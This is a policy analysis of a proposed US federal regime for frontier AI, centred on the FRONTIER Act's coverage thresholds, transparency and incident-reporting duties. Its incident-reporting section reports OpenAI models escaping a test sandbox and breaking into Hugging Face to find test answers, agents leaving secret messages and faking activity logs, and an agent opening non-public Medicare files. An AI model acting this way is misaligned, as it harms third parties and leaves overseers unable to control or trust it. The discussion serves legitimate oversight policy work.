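# A staged federal regime for frontier AI in the United States: transparency, independent audits, testing before release, and the power to halt

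## What a staged federal regime is and where US law stands

A staged federal regime for frontier AI is a body of US law that would govern the most capable general-purpose AI models in four stages, each stronger than the last. The first stage, transparency, requires the companies that build these models to publish how they manage severe risks and to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. The second, independent audit, requires an outsider to go into the company and check what it is doing. The third, pre-deployment evaluation, requires testing a model for dangerous capabilities before customers can use it. The fourth, halt authority, lets the government order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model.

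Congress has enacted none of the four stages. As of early December 2026, the binding rules written for frontier models come from a few states, and the federal arrangements for auditing and testing these models are voluntary. Several bills would change that. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) includes three of the four stages.

### What each stage adds

Transparency lets the public and the government see part of what a developer already knows. The FRONTIER Act would require the larger developers to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning their written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every covered developer would have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, to the Commerce Department. Developers would write all of this material themselves.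 The bill would forbid knowingly false statements in a transparency report, but an honest report can still be based on poor tests, and outside readers have little means of finding out.

In a compliance audit, auditors use their legal access to records and staff to check whether the developer follows its own framework. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company that writes an undemanding framework could pass the audit but fail the assessment. The FRONTIER Act provides for a yearly compliance audit of "large" developers and continuing adequacy assessment of "very large" ones by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses.

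Audits of this kind examine an organization on a regular schedule, while a pre-deployment evaluation tests one model just before its release. Testers might ask the model to help make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and then try to bypass the safeguards meant to prevent such help. The law can require only the test, or it can also forbid release until the government consents, which is an approval requirement.

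Halt authority is the legal power to order a model shut down, before or after its release. Legislators often call for a "kill switch", a phrase that covers both this power and a technical means of shutdown that a law can require the developer to build. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's work on a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would go to the company, whose engineers would have to carry it out.

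### The terms the bills rely on

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes job losses and biased hiring software, however much harm they do.

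The same bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training adjusts a model on large amounts of data until its outputs become useful, and training compute is the number of operations this takes. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold, so developers spread the work over very large numbers of chips. Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability because a company can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

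Training produces a set of numbers called model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. For this reason, the bill treats unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident, and an order to a developer has limited effect once the weights are public.

Under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model means making it available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The bill refers repeatedly to internal use but never defines it. Here it means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released. The missing definition is awkward because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. In July a test at OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.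 In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that an advanced system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. A law whose duties began only at release would not have covered that incident.

### Who does what

Congress would have to create the regime, and the Commerce Department would probably run it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills under consideration in early December, all of which would set up a new regulator in the department. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Secretary would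 hold the power to halt and would have to consult the Under Secretary, but would not need their agreement.

The Commerce Department already has an office that works on frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It cooperates voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes, and it has no statute of its own, so its existence depends on the department's leadership. The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years. The July bill does not mention CAISI. Any plan for government staff to test models under that bill would have to specify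 whether the new Under Secretary takes over CAISI's staff or hires new staff.

Private evaluators would do most of the checking under the FRONTIER Act, and the developers they check would pay them. Some advocates want more auditing than the bill provides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

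The states have legislated first. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three state frontier-safety statutes closely related to the bill: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California has since added two laws on auditing, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed around the start of September (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). SB 813 sets 1 January 2028 as the date for a state agency to designate independent verification organizations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors a year later. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports and could sue developers for penalties, but the bill would also displace much of state law on the subject.

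### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. They split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

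The frontier-safety part has moved more slowly. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, and the House referred it to the Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Obernolte told an industry conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

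Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unless H.R. 9925 becomes law first, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number. The same is true of the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced about a month before that date. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third bill that Hashim and colleagues count, the SAFE AI Act, is so far only a discussion draft. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, wrote it. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. In practice, any action on these three proposals will fall to the next Congress.

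Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They still cannot legislate alone. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than they have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. The president's attitude therefore matters, and AP describes Donald Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. House Democrats have also not settled who would write it. To protect their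 own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed select committee on AI.

For now the White House relies on a voluntary accord, which the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with Trump in September. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

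The federal government has still acted on frontier models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order asking developers to submit models for voluntary review before release and, about two weeks later, export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access worldwide. The administration could get a model off the market without a statute written for the purpose, but there was no published standard for when it would do so.

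### Four stages, separately available

For each stage, the table lists the main federal proposals that contain it and the closest thing that already exists. Its entries for the FRONTIER Act refer to the bill as introduced in July. The third row adds an older Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would require testing by the Energy Department before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.

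| Stage | What it requires | Federal proposal | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish risk plans and model reports; report incidents | FRONTIER Act | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 |
| Independent audit | Let outsiders check compliance and adequacy | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813; voluntary White House accord |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Test for dangerous capabilities before release | MONITOR Act; SAFE AI Act draft; Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Voluntary testing with CAISI |
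| Halt authority | Stop work on a model when ordered | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act draft | Export controls, used in June 2026 |

A legislature can adopt some stages and leave out others because each stage starts from a different event and assigns work to different people. Companies have a standing duty to publish, audits follow a schedule, evaluations take place before a planned release, and a halt order requires an emergency. California now has laws for the first two stages, but the bills Newsom signed this year contain no kill switch. In 2024 he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that contained one.

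The FRONTIER Act includes transparency, independent audits and the power to halt, but not testing before release, though some provisions come close. A developer's framework must cover how it uses third parties to assess its models, and its transparency report must disclose how far it did so for the model in question. An IVO must report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. But nothing in the bill requires a developer to wait for an outside assessment before releasing a model. A very large developer could finish a model between two IVO reports, publish its transparency report the same day and put the model on sale without any outsider having tested it.

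The case for leaving out the third stage is that testing every model before release takes time and skilled testers, and Trahan presented the July bill as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive." But leaving it out weakens the fourth stage. The Secretary can halt a model only after determining, at least provisionally, that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a compulsory test, the evidence has to come from the developer's own reports, an incident that has already happened, or an IVO, which must refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. The bill requires IVOs only for the very large developers, so for a smaller company's model, the Secretary may have little evidence besides the results of whatever tests the company chose to run.

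## Setting which developers and models are covered

Every duty in a frontier-AI law depends on a few definitions. Section 2 of the FRONTIER Act defines which harms matter, which models could cause them, and which companies owe duties. Section 3 specifies who may change the numbers in those definitions. A mistake in the definitions affects all four stages of the regime. For example, auditors have no right to enter a company that the law does not cover, and the Secretary cannot halt a model outside the definition.

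### What harm counts

The bill before the US House of Representatives counts only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without supervision. The developer's handling of the model must also contribute materially to the harm.

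The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count.

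The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did not mention cyber weapons and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The single-incident rule matters most for cybercrime. If a model ran a hundred separate extortion schemes that each cost victims $20 million, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single incident came near the threshold, and the bill does not define "incident".

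The weapons clause has another problem. It covers only help that is "not publicly available", while the exclusion for public information applies only to information from sources other than foundation models. If a freely downloadable model already gives the same help with a pathogen, a developer could argue that its own model's help is publicly available and poses no catastrophic risk. The exclusion suggests that the drafters did not intend this. Repeating the exclusion's wording about sources in the weapons clause would rule out this argument.

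The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-AI rules. The FRONTIER Act uses the same definition for the power to shut a product down and for deciding which dangers a developer should study, but a high bar is easier to defend for the first purpose than for the second.

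### Which models count

The 10^26 operations that make a foundation model a frontier model include those used in the original training run and in later changes, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

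The bill does not make clear whether a company that modifies another's model must count the computation used to train the original. It refers to changes that "the developer" makes to "a preceding foundation model" without saying whether the same developer must have trained both. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The startup becomes a frontier developer if the original training run counts toward its total, but is far below the threshold if only its own fine-tuning counts.

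The federal bill is also unclear about when coverage begins. It covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through a very large training run could claim that it does not have a frontier model yet. Adding "intends to use" from California's statute would close that gap. The statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack hosts, covers anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

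Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Yet *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the bill's top tier alone, which would require each to have trained a model above 10^26. Both counts can be right if some companies have passed the threshold without publishing their figures. The law would therefore depend on developers counting their own operations honestly, at least until an auditor or investigator checked the records.

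### Which companies count

Any company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, whatever its size. It becomes a large frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It becomes a very large one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward these totals, and the test repeats on the first day of every month.

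Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said in the announcement from Obernolte's office that tying coverage to substantial AI investment would let smaller companies spend their time building technology instead of dealing with federal red tape.

The table applies the tests to three invented companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 operations. The amounts are 36-month totals.

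| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Model and incident reports |
| Birch | $6 billion | $8 billion | Large | Also a risk framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Cedar | $12 billion | $15 billion | Very large | Also continuing assessment by an IVO |

Alder has spent three times the amount required for the large tier, but it does not have to write a framework because its revenue is too low. The same would be true of a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research and sold little. If the laboratory never released the model, it would not have to produce a transparency report either.

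Under the June draft, Alder would have had no duties as a frontier developer. That draft classified developers only by revenue in the previous calendar year, with a threshold of more than $50 million for a frontier developer and more than $500 million for a large one. *Congress moves at tech pace* had criticized the draft for letting a rich laboratory without revenue train frontier models without any duties, and it credits the July bill with fixing this. The fix is partial, since Alder is still exempt from the framework and audit requirements.

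The July bill requires less of Birch than the draft did. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have required large developers to hire an IVO. That would have included Birch, whose revenue averages $2 billion a year, well over the draft's $500 million threshold. The July bill requires only companies like Cedar to hire one.

Congress could remove the revenue test from the large tier and keep the spending test. Alder would then need a framework and an audit, and startups that had spent less than $1 billion would still be exempt. Revenue is a poor guide to risk because it includes a retailer's grocery sales but not the money investors put into a laboratory.

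The definition of an affiliate should also be changed. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. On a literal reading, a parent that owned its AI subsidiary directly could leave the subsidiary's spending out of the total. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would prevent that reading.

### Who may change the thresholds

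The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the office would have to review them, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish its reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

The case for raising the compute threshold is that computing gets cheaper, so more companies will cross a fixed threshold over time. A legal commentary on JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those models would be well behind the most capable ones, and a small office could not examine all of them closely.

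However, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take a ninth of that in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25. A company could then build a model just as dangerous as today's and have no duties under the bill.

Threefold is close to the best-known estimate, but the true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months. That would put the compute needed after two years between about 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations, which is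 less than a third of the threshold even at the slow end. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the rate for a skill such as designing a pathogen could be quite different.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to lower it. The bill's definition of harm is fixed at 50 people or $1 billion, and a model that can cause that harm does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, so the threshold should not rise just because the leading models improve. Society may get better at defending itself, but the Under Secretary should have to show that before exempting a model.

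The bill's tiers already provide much of the protection that a raise-only rule would give companies against a regulator that keeps expanding its own reach. If the compute threshold fell to 10^25, a small developer would have to file only model and incident reports, though emergency orders could also apply to its model. Based on Epoch AI's figures for May, the number of covered models would rise from three to about eighteen.

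The EU has a narrower option, in which its AI Office can designate an individual model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, making it subject to the strictest duties. An early version of California's SB 53 proposed a slower process, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and the legislature would have decided whether to cover them. The EU approach fits a federal bill better, because a capability could spread well before Congress passed an amendment. Requiring written findings and allowing appeals would limit abuse of the power to designate models.

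Whoever has the power to update the thresholds needs enough staff to use it. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends assigning updates to a body with the necessary information and expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the bill, lists the threshold review as one of the new office's many tasks, along with licensing IVOs and reading every incident report from developers. The drafters also need to correct the update rule's cross-references, because it cites subsections (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, which has numbered definitions and no lettered subsections.

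### Compute or company size

Compute became the standard trigger for coverage when developers were improving models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track the resources this required and roughly predict what a larger run would produce. Caputo also points to growing evidence that this way of improving models was coming to an end, which would undermine rules that assume it.

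Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies rather than individual models. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. A threshold based on training operations leaves out the computing a model uses while answering. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which worked through a problem before answering and did better when given more computing power to do so. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 1047.

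The count is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computing used to generate artificial training data, repeat work after a failed run, or continue a model's learning after release. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether any of these count. Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than individually.

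In comments on a draft report about California's frontier policy, LawAI defends compute as an initial filter and suggests pairing it with tests of what models can do. One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes a related criterion for reviewing the state's definitions, which is whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them. Capability tests come later, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought them under the law. That objection is weaker if compute or spending has already brought the developer under the law and someone else runs the tests.

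Spending can also be hard to measure. A company that uses one data center for both training and cloud customers has to divide the cost between them. A company could also try to spread its research across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would catch this because so few companies are at the frontier, and other areas of law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

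The FRONTIER Act covers a company only if it meets both a compute test and a spending test. A company that spent $20 billion but trained every model with just under 10^26 operations would have no duties under the act. The law would be better if it covered any developer that either trained a model above the compute threshold or spent more than a set amount on AI development. It would then include lightly funded companies with very large models as well as rich companies with efficient ones.

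### Models that fall outside both tests

Even that combination would miss some dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those developers.

This could happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets much of its ability for far less computing. A test based on the developer's spending covers the small model if the larger model's owner trains it, but not if a small outside company does. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them. CSIS sees a reason for dropping them, since a rule that names one technique would miss later ones. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, names no technique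 and covers any model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. That would reach low-cost models from well-funded companies, but still not those from a small outside company. The FRONTIER Act mentions models trained on another model's outputs only in its emergency-order section, so they could be halted without ever having been subject to reporting or audits.

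Open weights cause a similar problem. The original developer may be covered, but anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards for almost nothing. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million, which would have missed these cheap changes. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover thousands of hobbyists and researchers. It is more practical to act before the original developer releases the weights.

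The FRONTIER Act's definitions cover foreign developers if they operate in interstate or foreign commerce. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States would probably qualify. A company that only posts free weights on a website abroad has a better argument that it is not covered. It is also unclear how the spending test would apply, because it counts only money paid or incurred "in interstate or foreign commerce" and may exclude salaries and electricity paid for in China. Even if a court decided that the Act covered such a company, the company might have no American staff to question and no American assets from which to collect a penalty.

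## Writing transparency and incident-reporting duties

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act sets out what a covered developer must disclose. Some of the documents would be public, and others would go confidentially to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Much of the wording matches the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, so Congress can learn from most of a year's experience with similar language.

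### The published framework

Large developers would have to write a frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. The deadline is one year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests its models against them. It must explain how the test results affect decisions to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover the company's use of outside assessors and recognized best practices, its security for unreleased weights, its response to critical safety incidents, its internal governance, and how it updates the framework.

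California's list requires a developer to describe how it applies mitigations, meaning safeguards that reduce a risk. The federal bill seems to have dropped this item in drafting, because it requires a developer to explain how it reviews "such mitigation" but has no earlier item requiring it to describe any. The federal bill also lacks California's separate item on risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. Congress should add both items.

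A framework can cover every required topic and still commit the company to very little, and disputes over compliance are likely whenever a company writes the rules it must follow. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had complied with the law, and the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

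Unlike SB 53, the federal bill has a remedy for vague frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review the requirements every year. They could require numerical thresholds, or require a company to name the safeguards it will apply when a model crosses one. If the requirements only repeat the statute's list of topics, frameworks will stay as vague as they are now.

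Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

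Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could make a significant change to its framework without anyone's consent, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days after the change. A company about to break a commitment could therefore delete it first and explain later. Requiring 30 days' public notice before a company weakens a commitment would at least give the Under Secretary time to object, and the minimum requirements would limit how much the company could weaken it.

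### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one, such as by releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. The report gives basic facts, including the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also include each catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its framework, the results, and how much outsiders took part.

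However, only large developers need a framework. A smaller company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could argue that it has made no assessments "pursuant to" a framework and so has none to report. Its transparency report might then list the model's languages without mentioning biological weapons. California explicitly requires risk summaries only from large developers. If Congress wants them from every frontier developer, the bill should require each one to report any tests for catastrophic risk it has run, or to state that it has run none.

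The ban on knowingly false or misleading statements is also narrow, because it covers only the transparency report. SB 53 covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes it. For large developers, it also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. Both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, so the main gap is in what companies tell the public outside the report.

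A developer could delay publishing its report when a release is confidential for security reasons, such as a release to a defense customer, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release.

### Risks from internal use

A transparency report comes too late for a model that the company is already using for its own research. Every three months, large developers would therefore have to send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. A company could propose a different schedule, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to it. In California, a company that wants a different schedule only has to choose a reasonable one and tell the state.

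SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that does no assessments has no summary to submit. The federal bill's wording, "an assessment", implies that the developer must do one, but the bill sets no standard for it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying reporting duties to risk assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements. A rule could specify which risks a company must test for and which models it must include, starting with the most capable model it uses internally.

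### When an incident starts the clock

The FRONTIER Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

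A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary, starting when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The bill's 72-hour reporting duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour paragraph, which mentions only law enforcement. A developer could conclude that it should report the most dangerous incidents to law enforcement instead of the Commerce Department. The bill should state that the 24-hour report is required in addition to the 72-hour report.

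In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks and placed the models in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

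California did not treat the hack as a reportable incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. It fell short because SB 53 counts a loss of control or a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena found the same definition in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Deception was the only remaining ground for reporting, and they doubted that the hack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it did.

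Evidence that emerged after the hearing strengthens the case that there was deception. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. An official deciding on 10 August did not have that report.

The hack would probably qualify as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, a category that requires no injury. OpenAI's models left the environment it had put them in and attacked a company it had not told them to attack. But the bill neither defines "loss of control" nor expressly lets the Under Secretary define it. A developer could argue that it kept control as long as it could still switch the models off. Congress could settle this by defining the term to include any case in which a model gets around limits on its access to computers or networks.

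It is harder to say when the 72 hours would have started. If they started on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, the report would have been due on 23 July. OpenAI's public announcement came before that deadline, but the bill would also have required a report through the government's channel. Mission Local reports, however, that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If that activity was enough for a reasonable belief that it had lost control of a model, the report would have been due about two months earlier. The outside investigators could not settle this, because OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated.

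A deadline that starts only when the developer learns of an incident also rewards poor monitoring, since a company that keeps few logs learns of incidents later. The bill could count the deadline from when the developer knew or should have known of the incident, and require developers to monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI asked California to impose a monitoring duty in August.

**The Medicare portal.** In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened non-public files in June on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It told the government on 10 September. The incident involved no weights and was far from a catastrophe. Whether OpenAI had lost control is debatable. If the agent was following instructions and went further than it should have, OpenAI could call this a mistake in carrying out a task, and the bill gives no test for distinguishing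 such a mistake from a loss of control.

If the incident did count, OpenAI reported it late. Even if it learned of the files on the last day of August, its report would have been due on 3 September, a week before it told the government. If it learned on 1 August, the report would have been due on 4 August and was 37 days late.

Neither case fits the definition well because the definition doesn't mention a model breaking into someone else's computer, which is the most obvious description of what happened. OpenAI's request to California would have covered conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would include the Hugging Face hack, but it would include the Medicare files only if the agent had to get past a security control to reach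 them. Adding "unauthorized access by a frontier model to a third party's computer system or non-public data" to the federal definition would cover both cases.

Reporting duties could overwhelm a small office with minor reports. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting burden to the severity of the incident. The law can require a short notice for a wide range of incidents and detailed reports only for the serious ones, with more time to write them once the company has contained the problem. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its first report but does not require a follow-up.

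It also doesn't require developers to warn victims. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its systems on its own, but a hospital with a small technical staff might not. A developer that learns its model has entered someone's system should have to tell the owner, and 72 hours seems a reasonable limit for that too.

Reporting rules should cover what a report contains as well as when it is due. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have wanted to know about the Hugging Face incident, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warning signs. The Under Secretary could require such details by regulation, but Section 4 does not include a power to demand documents or question staff when a report is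 incomplete.

### Registration, redactions and fines

Starting a year after enactment, a large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, release or operate a frontier model. The statement would name the company, its offices, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, main owners include anyone who has held 5 percent or more in the past five years, but for a public company they include only holders of at least 50 percent. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered developers and charge them fees to cover the cost. The penalty for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day.

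Developers could black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The federal bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds California allows. A framework consists largely of risk-prevention mechanisms, so a company could black out most of its substance and still comply.

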